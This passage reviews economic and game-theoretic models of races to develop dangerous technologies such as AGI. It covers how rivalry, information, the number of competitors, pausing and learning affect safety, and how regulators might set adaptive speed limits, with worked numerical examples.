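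Uncertainty about the winner helps more when capabilities are public, because the danger then comes mainly from close races. When capabilities are private, the danger comes mainly from states that know they are weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore found public information less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public information became the more dangerous of the two at an m of 6, where a state that is 0.2 ahead wins 77 percent of the time. That threshold applies only to those values of enmity and µ. Under the original formulas, the same values give a 49 percent chance of disaster with either kind of information.

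The two papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both find that total ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, and that public knowledge can be better or worse than private knowledge. Whether rivals should reveal their progress depends on how close they are, how much they mind losing and how reliably a small lead brings victory, and people in a real race can seldom measure any of these.

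Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with history. In the late 1950s the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. Secrecy made this race worse, as the United States built missiles in a hurry and learned only in 1961 that it had 40 while the Soviets had 4. In the case of Sputnik, information sped up the race. The launch in October 1957 showed two close rivals where they stood, and the Americans accelerated a satellite programme they had not treated as urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race with its rivals. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are weak tests, because a country can build missiles quickly without building them unsafely, and the paper does not measure how many precautions either side dropped.

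Their account of the atomic bomb has a similar weakness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were spending heavily and working in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the race had become more decisive. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have raised enmity and could explain much of the change.

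### One rival or many

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, every competitor ends up with a product, and each decides how far to loosen the restrictions on it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger. A catastrophe happens if the least restricted product passes a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

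A competitor that is more cautious than its least cautious rival gives up competitive strength without making anyone safer, because the least safe product already determines the risk. All the competitors therefore choose the same level of safety, and the one that most wants to win determines that level, so one reckless firm among ten leads the other nine to act just as recklessly.

In Polborn's model, catastrophe is most likely with two competitors, as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose that winning is worth a tenth of that loss, that risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and that a firm 10 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 6.7 percent with two competitors and 2.6 percent with ten. If the same advantage wins 95 percent of the time, the chances are 42 and 21 percent. Risk falls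 with more rivals because a little extra strength is less likely to beat all of them, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the firm that causes it. These are the least risky outcomes the model allows. It is also always possible that every firm drops all its restrictions, since no firm gains by keeping its own once the others have dropped theirs.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which makes the race more dangerous.

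They also found a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose the winner gets 10 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 100 if there is one, and the probability of a catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of 8 − 20 = −12. A firm that stays out while others race can expect −20, and one that enters with an even chance of winning can expect −16, so it enters.

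Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the same critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A rule that restricts computing power could therefore increase risk when there are few firms, even though it could reduce risk when there are many.

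Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, helps explain why the models disagree about the effect of the number of competitors. If the industry's total hazard is fixed regardless of how many laboratories share it, each laboratory answers for a smaller part of the danger it adds as others join, and so races harder. If each new laboratory brings its own hazard, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated. In Polborn's model, competitors share one hazard, but each suffers the whole loss. To judge whether a merger would make a technology safer, a regulator first has to find out which description fits the industry.

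Gan's model also distinguishes between knowing a rival's progress and sharing it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when teams are level, because each can get ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding immediately are always level, but none can get ahead, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan admits that real releases fall short of this because they come late and laboratories keep some research private.

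### Relaxing the assumptions

In the basic model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. But a competitor that loses may already have run dangerous tests. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, both sides took less care, because each bore only part of the consequences of its own choice. If the two sides contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1, and neither side knows its capability, safety falls by up to half. Winning may also settle less than the model's winner-takes-all prize implies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first country to build an AGI that does what its makers want would still face other catastrophic risks, such as misuse.

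The assumption that a disaster harms every competitor matters just as much. A chemical plant explosion may ruin the plant's owner but leave a distant competitor unharmed. Suppose the follower in the worked example gets 0.5 whether the leader's technology works or causes a disaster. The follower then has less reason to overtake, so the leader can keep a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 30 percent. The worst results therefore apply to accidents that harm the whole industry or the world.

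The competitors in all these models also choose only once, so they cannot respond when a rival slows down or learn from what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms instead choose their speed at every moment and can pause. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, but can also lead them to wait and learn from another firm's deployment. The models also assume that competitors calculate perfectly, which experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test.

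The assumption that more safety means less speed is most realistic for rare failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports it with the example of a company that may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a release for more testing. But brakes that work make a car both safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that fierce competition should encourage a good deal of safety spending for many types of accident. It also argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks. Customers notice when a product often fails and buy another, but they cannot notice a failure that has not happened yet, so a firm gets little credit for spending money to prevent one.

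Rare failures also weaken the main reason teams in these models have to keep precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with no precautions will certainly cause a disaster, which is why the follower in the worked example eventually concedes. If dropping every precaution brings only a 1 percent chance of disaster, a follower facing a lead of 0.2 adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk by overtaking, which is worth it even at an enmity of 0.01. The follower therefore drops all its precautions, and the leader keeps only the 0.2 that its lead allows. The chance of disaster is then 0.8 percent, out of a possible 1 percent, whether enmity is 1 or 0.01.

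Polborn's model gives a similar result. With the values that produced a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe for two competitors, but a technology whose worst possible risk is 1 percent, both competitors drop every restriction because neither has enough reason to hold back. A 1 percent risk can still be unacceptable if the disaster would harm everyone or if many such races take place.

Unlike competitors in the basic model, real developers of a technology that seldom fails do not know exactly how much risk they are taking. During the Second World War, some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, said he would stop if the chance were more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty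 was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. In an early hydrogen bomb test, the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as the designers had calculated, because they had treated lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, as almost inert.

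## Race theory: when competitors wait, stop or deploy

Competitors in a real race can wait to learn more, stop for good, or respond to what a rival does, rather than only choosing a level of safety once.

### Waiting to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the choice between deploying and waiting in international races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes the model as a dynamic race to implement a risky technology, in which waiting allows more learning. An invented example shows how the hostility between two states and the capability of the one behind could affect such a race.

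Suppose the leading state can deploy a technology today, with a 60 percent chance that it works and a 40 percent chance of a disaster that harms everyone. If the leader first spends a year studying the risk, the chance of success rises to 90 percent. During that year, the lagging state may catch up and deploy first, with only a 60 percent chance of success. Let q be the chance that the lagging state deploys first, which rises with its capability. The payoffs are again 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe win, where e is enmity.

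Deploying today is worth 0.6 to the leader. Waiting is worth 0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q(1 − e), so the leader waits only if

q < 1/(1 + 2e)

With no enmity, the leader waits unless the laggard is certain to overtake it. At an enmity of 0.5, it waits if the laggard's chance of overtaking it is below one half, and at an enmity of 1, only if that chance is below one third. The leader can therefore wait and learn if its rival is weak, even when enmity is high, or if it would not much mind losing to a strong rival.

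Now suppose the laggard has caught up, so either state could deploy today. Enmity is 0.5, and if both states act at the same time, each is equally likely to win. Each state's expected payoff is 0.675 if both wait a year and 0.45 if both deploy today. If only one deploys today, it can expect 0.6 and its rival 0.3. Each state therefore prefers to wait if it thinks the other will wait, and to deploy if it thinks the other will deploy. Both waiting and both deploying are equilibria, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If enmity is above two thirds, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy.

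### When the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that two rivals would not both wait, however large the disaster they risk. The paper models pre-emption, which means acting early to stop a rival from acting first, and its main case is the race to build AGI.

In Tan's model, the first player to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the technology works and this player wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

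- for the player who deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other player: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so a player prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, the prize is 20, the technology works with probability 0.8, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. Going first has an expected value of −14 and coming second has an expected value of −20, so both players hurry to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the values fall to −194 and −200, but going first is still better by 6. Tan calls the range of prizes that produce this behaviour the "suicide region". In this example, it starts at a prize of 12.5, above which going first is better than coming second, and ends at the prize where deployment breaks even. That prize is 37.5 when the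 loss from a disaster is 100 and 262.5 when the loss is 1,000, so a larger disaster makes the region wider.

The cancellation depends on an assumption about what happens when a player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys anyway, and just as safely. Suppose instead that the rival deploys only with probability p. Holding back is then worth −p(1 − π)D, and a player goes first only if

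πV − I > (1 − p)(1 − π)D

The size of the disaster now affects the decision. With D at 100, the player goes first only if it thinks the rival is more than 70 percent likely to deploy, and with D at 1,000 that threshold rises to 97 percent. A larger shared disaster therefore deters the player from going first, unless it is almost certain that its own restraint would change nothing.

Tan makes the same point with a comparison to nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds back can expect peace to continue, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which both players can settle on restraint if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan thinks this model describes the time before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each side should expect its rival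 to press on. Whether a particular race has reached that stage is an empirical question that the models cannot settle.

The result also depends on the assumption that both players are equally safe. If a player believes its technology is safer than its rival's, the advantage of going first grows by D multiplied by the difference in the probability of success. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, a disaster costing 100 adds 10 to that advantage, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment in the example. With this belief, a larger potential disaster speeds up the race. If each player believes it is the safer one, both hurry to reduce the risk of disaster.

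Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people survive, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But in Tan's formula, the prize needed to make going first worthwhile depends on the probability that the technology works. If a warning shot lowered both players' estimate of that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the required prize would double from 12.5 to 25, and players competing for a prize of 20 would hold back. A warning shot can therefore slow the race by changing how likely competitors think failure is, even if changing how much damage they expect would not.

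Sharing the prize is a more reliable remedy in this model because it directly reduces the advantage of going first. If the loser receives 40 percent of the prize in the example, going first is worthwhile only when the prize is above 62.5, which is also the threshold for deployment to benefit the two players combined. Tan also considers making the first player post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the loss that the disaster would cause each player, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against global ruin.

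### A race in which each side can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that a high risk of disaster can end a race. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A disaster can happen as long as the more advanced technology is still advancing. The probability of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, is called the hazard rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If both firms stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

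Suppose that two firms share a fixed market. If their technologies are at levels a and b, the first firm's share of the profit is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

and the hazard rate is 0.1t when the leading technology is at level t. A firm that advances a little further raises its own profit at a proportional rate equal to its rival's market share. It also risks losing everything at the rate 0.1t. It should therefore continue as long as its rival's share is greater than 0.1t.

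Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a monopolist would stop, and by a monopolist they mean a firm whose rival is stuck at level zero. As this firm advances, its rival's market share shrinks, falling to 0.1t when t is about 1.6. The firm then has about 84 percent of the market.

The upper limit comes from a firm that is level with its rival and always wrongly believes that the rival is about to stop. The rival's share stays at one half, so the firm finds it worthwhile to go on until 0.1t reaches 0.5, at t = 5.

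The chance that a disaster has happened by the time the technology reaches level t is 1 − exp(−0.05t²), which is about 12 percent at the lower limit and 71 percent at the upper limit. The equilibrium lies between these limits, with the firms either stopping together at 5 or stopping at different levels below 5. For example, if one firm stopped at 2.15, the other would do best to continue to 3, where the chance of disaster is 36 percent.

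Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this kind of market with a hazard that grows exponentially, but the linear hazard used here also meets each of their assumptions. The hazard never falls as the technology advances, and a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A more advanced rival does not weaken a firm's incentive to advance, because that incentive equals the rival's share. Once the rival has stopped, the incentive minus the hazard keeps falling as the firm goes on, because the rival's share shrinks while the hazard grows. Expected profits are finite because no firm can earn more than the whole market.

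Neither firm goes past 5 because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. Beyond that level, a firm would want to stop once its rival had, so neither loses anything by stopping first. Competition can still push the technology far beyond what the firms would choose together. In a fixed market, two firms that advance side by side each keep half the profit, so the risk they take gains them nothing, and they would stop at zero if they could make a binding agreement.

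A more dangerous technology shortens this race. If the hazard were 0.2t, the upper limit would fall to 2.5 and the chance of a disaster by that point would fall to 46 percent. If the hazard were at least 0.5 from the start, both firms would stop immediately. A less dangerous technology is more worrying for rare failures, because each step would be safer but firms could take many more of them. If the hazard were 0.01t, the upper limit would rise to 50, and firms that went that far would almost certainly have a disaster on the way.

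Tan's conclusion differs from this one mainly because a pause achieves different things in the two models. If a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model were certain that its rival would never stop, it could not end the danger by stopping and would only lose market share, so it would race until disaster, as Tan's players do. In Tan's model, the size of the disaster affects the decision once holding back has some chance of stopping the rival. Tan also varies the damage that a disaster does, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its likelihood and fix the damage at the loss of all future profit.

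Their result also holds only if the danger ends when development ends. Some technologies stay dangerous after their makers stop improving them, as a reactor does while it is running. Fudenberg and Koh show that the growth of the hazard then restrains firms, whereas a high but steady hazard can prolong the race. Suppose a firm discounts future profit at 4 percent a year and its next step would raise the yearly hazard by one percentage point. If the hazard is now 1 percent, the step reduces the value of the firm's future profits by about 17 percent. If it is already 16 percent, the step reduces that value by only about 5 percent, because the firm already expects less future profit.

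### Late news and doubtful rivals

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and its rival's continued work could still cause a disaster. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes a possible equilibrium.

In their numerical example, two firms have already reached the point where further progress is too dangerous to be worthwhile. For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74. Racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. This is a very long delay, because a race in this example lasts one unit on average before disaster. With faster news, the firms always stop eventually,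 but each would rather stop second, so they go further than they would if news were immediate.

Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay if the hazard has an upper limit. The market-share example above does not meet that condition, because its hazard grows without limit.

Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop causes more trouble than delay alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's rival may be irrational and never stop. The table shows what four plans are worth to a rational firm in their example if it thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is also rational. Even that small chance can be enough to justify stopping, because stopping together is worth much more than racing.

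| Average delay of news | Stop on an agreed date | Race on until news comes that the rival has stopped | Stop first, hoping the rival will follow | Race for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

In the second and third columns, a rational rival stops on the agreed date. With a delay of 3, a firm does best by keeping the agreement, because waiting for proof would leave it in danger for too long. Endless racing is also an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by stopping first.

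When the delay falls to 1, a firm loses less by waiting for proof, so waiting becomes its best plan. This is true for both firms, so neither stops, and the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. Greater transparency, meaning that competitors see each other's progress and pauses sooner or more accurately, has broken an agreement that could hold with a longer delay.

When the delay falls to 0.5, a firm does slightly better by stopping first than by racing for ever, because a rational rival would follow soon enough. This makes stopping possible again, but Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing for ever is at most about 90 percent. With immediate news, that limit falls to about 30 percent. If trust is below about 5 percent, even immediate news does not prevent the race.

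Tan sees a different danger in transparency. A laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Reliable monitoring can still calm a race while no competitor is close to deploying, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind has time to be careful. Monitoring therefore works best when competitors trust each other somewhat, or when the loser keeps part of the prize.

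### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that must cope with the technology, rises at a constant speed g. Firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and g is below 1, so their capability can rise faster than the threshold. There is a risk only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. If firms pause at that point, the risk continues until the threshold catches up. Pacing here means developing no faster than the threshold rises.

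Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on how it compares with two values:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level on the threshold race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.

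For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two values are 0.5 and 1. When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5, so they accept a hazard below 0.5. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of 1 in its own profit, so it slows down only to avoid a hazard greater than 1. If the hazard is not constant, the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

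In the middle region, the outcome depends on how each firm expects the other to respond. With a hazard equivalent to 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing together, which is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, to racing together, which is worth 0.345. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.340, because the rival catches up completely and the race resumes. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race permanently once the other breaks away.

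Rare failures tend to fall in the lowest region because their hazard in any given year is low. In the model, a firm's only loss from a disaster is its own future profit, so an accident that kills a million people counts no more than one that closes the industry. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account. Higher risk helps here only because profit-seeking firms notice it, and rare failures may give them too little evidence to do so.

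Faster progress in safety also favours pacing. Raising g to 0.8 in the example lowers the two values to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm that advances faster than safety then gains less over one that keeps pace with it. But a leader far ahead of the threshold may race forever, since waiting for safety would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to danger for too long.

Fudenberg and Koh then allow firms to hide their progress. Each firm develops a system internally and deploys it after a fixed delay, and its rival sees the system only at deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.7, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is at most about 0.2 units of time. With a hazard of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.6. Pacing can be sustained at any delay if the hazard is 1 or more, but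 at no delay if it is below 0.5. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay.

Firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. The September paper finds that earlier information makes pacing easier, whereas July's *Racing to Ruin* found that it can break an agreement to stop. Both can be right, because firms in the September paper never suspect that a rival is incapable of restraint. Earlier information exposes cheating in both papers, but in *Racing to Ruin* it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

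### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Nobody has measured how strongly each of these incentives affects real firms. Gan calculates their size in a hypothetical scenario in which three AI laboratories race through the period between AI automating machine-learning engineering and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. In this scenario, a laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize.

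Gan asks how much safety a month of delay must buy before a laboratory will accept it. Racing laboratories slow down only while one more month would lower the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.083, or 8.3 percent. This figure has three parts:

- 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, because profits are worth less if they arrive later.
- 0.5 points come from the shared hazard, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
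- 7.5 points come from the contest, because a laboratory that delays alone is less likely to win the prize.

A common rule that bound all three laboratories and maximized their joint profits would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. Slowing down together does not change who wins, and the rule counts the whole danger. The effect on speed is large:

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
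|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is about 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If each laboratory instead first has to count all of the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The contest's share averages about 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

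Gan presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research on stronger systems, then chose the strength of the contest that would produce this behaviour. The contest therefore had to account for whatever part of the behaviour discounting and the shared hazard could not. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

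In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a fixed level of research, so it cannot later pause in response to a rival's pause. It can still take a rival's commitment to restraint into account when choosing that level. If the prize is large compared with what every laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down a little, but they speed up if the prize is comparatively small. The main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small act of restraint by one laboratory has no effect on the others.

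Delay is valuable in this model only because safety researchers learn during it. If each month of safety research produced a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe at an unchanged speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing laboratories would respond by going faster, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. If researchers learned nothing as time passed, slowing down would only keep people exposed to dangerous systems for longer, so racing laboratories would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

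## Models of how fast to deploy while the risk is being learned

Competitors often deploy a technology faster than they would if they chose a speed together, but this doesn't determine how fast they should deploy it. An authority that set one speed for everyone and weighed both benefits and harms would still have to decide how much to deploy before it knew how dangerous the technology was. Its best choice depends largely on whether people learn about the danger by waiting or by using the technology.

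### When knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be capable of causing a disaster, which would come at a random time and damage every sector using the technology. Some of those sectors could not then switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

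In this model, people learn only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that the technology is safe, however many sectors use it. In the numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Twenty years without a disaster lower that chance to about 8 percent, and forty lower it to about 3 percent.

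A sector should switch when its yearly gain from the new technology exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the loss if the sector is stuck with the technology after a disaster)

Here μ is the current chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the example λ is 0.05, η is one half, and a disaster does yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The formula gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new one:

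| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 percent | 0% | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.8 percent | under 1% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 58% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. A faster-improving technology takes longer to spread through the whole economy. The model assumes that damage grows with the technology's power, so being stuck with a faster-improving technology is worse. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a few years of delay means losing a smaller share of the total.

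Delay could do more harm than in this example when people need the technology now. The old and new technologies start out equally good in the example, so waiting loses almost no benefit in the early years. If the slower of the two new technologies were 20 percent better than the old one from the start, the first sectors should switch in about year 3 instead of year 18, and the last in about year 35 instead of year 43.

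Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the harm. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm counts damage of four times its output as only twice its output. With the slower-improving technology, firms in such a sector switch in about year 29, when they should switch in about year 40. A tax equal to the expected harm that firms ignore would correct this, but the regulator would have to calculate it separately for every sector.

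A single tax for the whole economy is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which sectors switch to the new technology. That order may be wrong, because the sectors that could do the most harm to society sometimes have the least to lose themselves. Disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting the rest choose freely. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation whenever firms in every sector bear less than the full harm. The regulator still has to know which sectors are the most dangerous, which is hard if none of them has had an accident yet.

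### When harms come to light through use

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn. Gans (2024) makes this the central assumption of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, nobody discovers a harm unless people use the technology, so limiting its use also slows learning about its harms.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case each period of use also does damage of 4. People can stop using it at any time. One period of use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so a society that could not learn whether it was harmful would not use the technology.

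If a period of use always reveals the harm, society should start at once. It expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but there is a 70 percent chance that the technology proves harmless and brings a gain of 1 in the second, so the expected total is 0.5.

If laboratory tests have a 90 percent chance of finding the harm while nobody uses the technology, waiting a period is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.03 × 3 = 0.61, which is better than starting at once. If the tests have only a 50 percent chance, waiting is worth 0.25 and starting at once is better. Waiting is the better choice when the tests' chance of finding the harm is above about 78 percent.

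Gans expects laboratory tests to work best for physical products and to miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but alter public debate once millions of people use it. In the opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

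If society can't stop using the technology once it starts, Gans finds that partial adoption can be best. With the numbers above and a 20 percent chance of harm, a society that learns by doing should start at two thirds of full use and expand if no harm appears, whereas one that could learn nothing would adopt fully. With a 26 percent chance of harm, the society that learns should start at about half of full use, although it would not start at all if it couldn't learn. With a 30 percent chance, it should not start, because the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology outweighs the value of learning whether it is harmful.

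### Why rarity weakens the case for starting early

In Gans's model, full adoption is certain to reveal a harm within one period. That is reasonable for a harm that affects many users, such as a leak of customers' details from a payment system, but not for a rare failure. Suppose the harmful technology in the reversible example does the same damage on average, but through accidents that happen on average once in ten periods of full use and cost 40 each. After one period of full use without an accident, the chance that the technology is harmful falls only from 30 to 28 percent. Another period of use would still lose money on average, so if there are only two periods, society should not start using the technology.

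Using the technology can still be worthwhile if it will be useful for long enough. The table shows how long it must be useful, assuming society stops using it after the first accident and values later benefits as much as earlier ones.

| How a harmful technology does its damage | Chance that one period of use reveals the harm | Periods of useful life needed before starting is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
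| 4 in every period | 100% | 2 |
| 40 in one period out of ten | 10% | 7 |
| 400 in one period out of a hundred | 1% | 54 |

Average damage is the same in every row, so rarer accidents make early use less attractive only because people learn more slowly from it. In the last row, they may learn from an accident that causes damage of 400.

The rarity of a failure is not always a reason to wait, though. If the failure requires several conditions to coincide and nobody is running the technology, researchers learn from a year of waiting only if they use it to look for those conditions.

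Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, look for a compromise between waiting and full release. A developer can release a product to a limited number of users, watch what happens, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it. If n people take part, the chance of learning something useful is

(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed to be certain of learning, and α is between 0 and 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is one half, 100 users give a 10 percent chance and 2,500 give a 50 percent chance. The first few testers are therefore the most valuable, and if the product is too risky for immediate release but can be withdrawn later, some testing is always better than none.

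That conclusion is weaker for rare failures. By the rule of three, an accident that happens to one user in a million has a 95 percent chance of occurring at least once among about 3 million users. Setting κ to 3 million and α to one half would imply a 1.8 percent chance of learning something from a trial of 1,000 people. The real chance of an accident in that trial is 0.1 percent, because each extra user adds about as much to the chance as the one before.

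Guerreiro and colleagues also explain why taxes may not be enough to control developers. A developer that is too optimistic will underestimate any future bill for damages. A regulator could instead charge in advance for expected harm, but the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. They therefore want the regulator to decide whether a product needs a limited trial and, after the trial, whether to allow general release. They note that more than 50 financial regulators already let firms test products on a limited number of customers.

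### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Most real technologies involve both kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that learn both as the technology spreads and as time passes. These two kinds of learning can depend on each other. A side effect that takes ten years to appear will not show up in a million people who have used a product for one year, or in laboratory work that began before anybody used it.

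In this model, the firm can scale the technology up but cannot scale it down. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society, because it ignores some of the harm or keeps an unusually large part of the gains. The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date that depends on what the regulator has learned by then. For example, a regulator might let a company fly 100 delivery drones this year and 1,000 next year if inspections go well, but keep the limit at 100 if inspectors find a fault in the batteries. The firm pays nothing as long as it stays under the cap.

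The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much risk it is willing to take. When the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can beat the regulator's own best choice. A firm that knows more can only use that knowledge to go slower than the cap allows. Since the firm cares less than society about harm, any news bad enough to slow it down would also make society want it to slow down.

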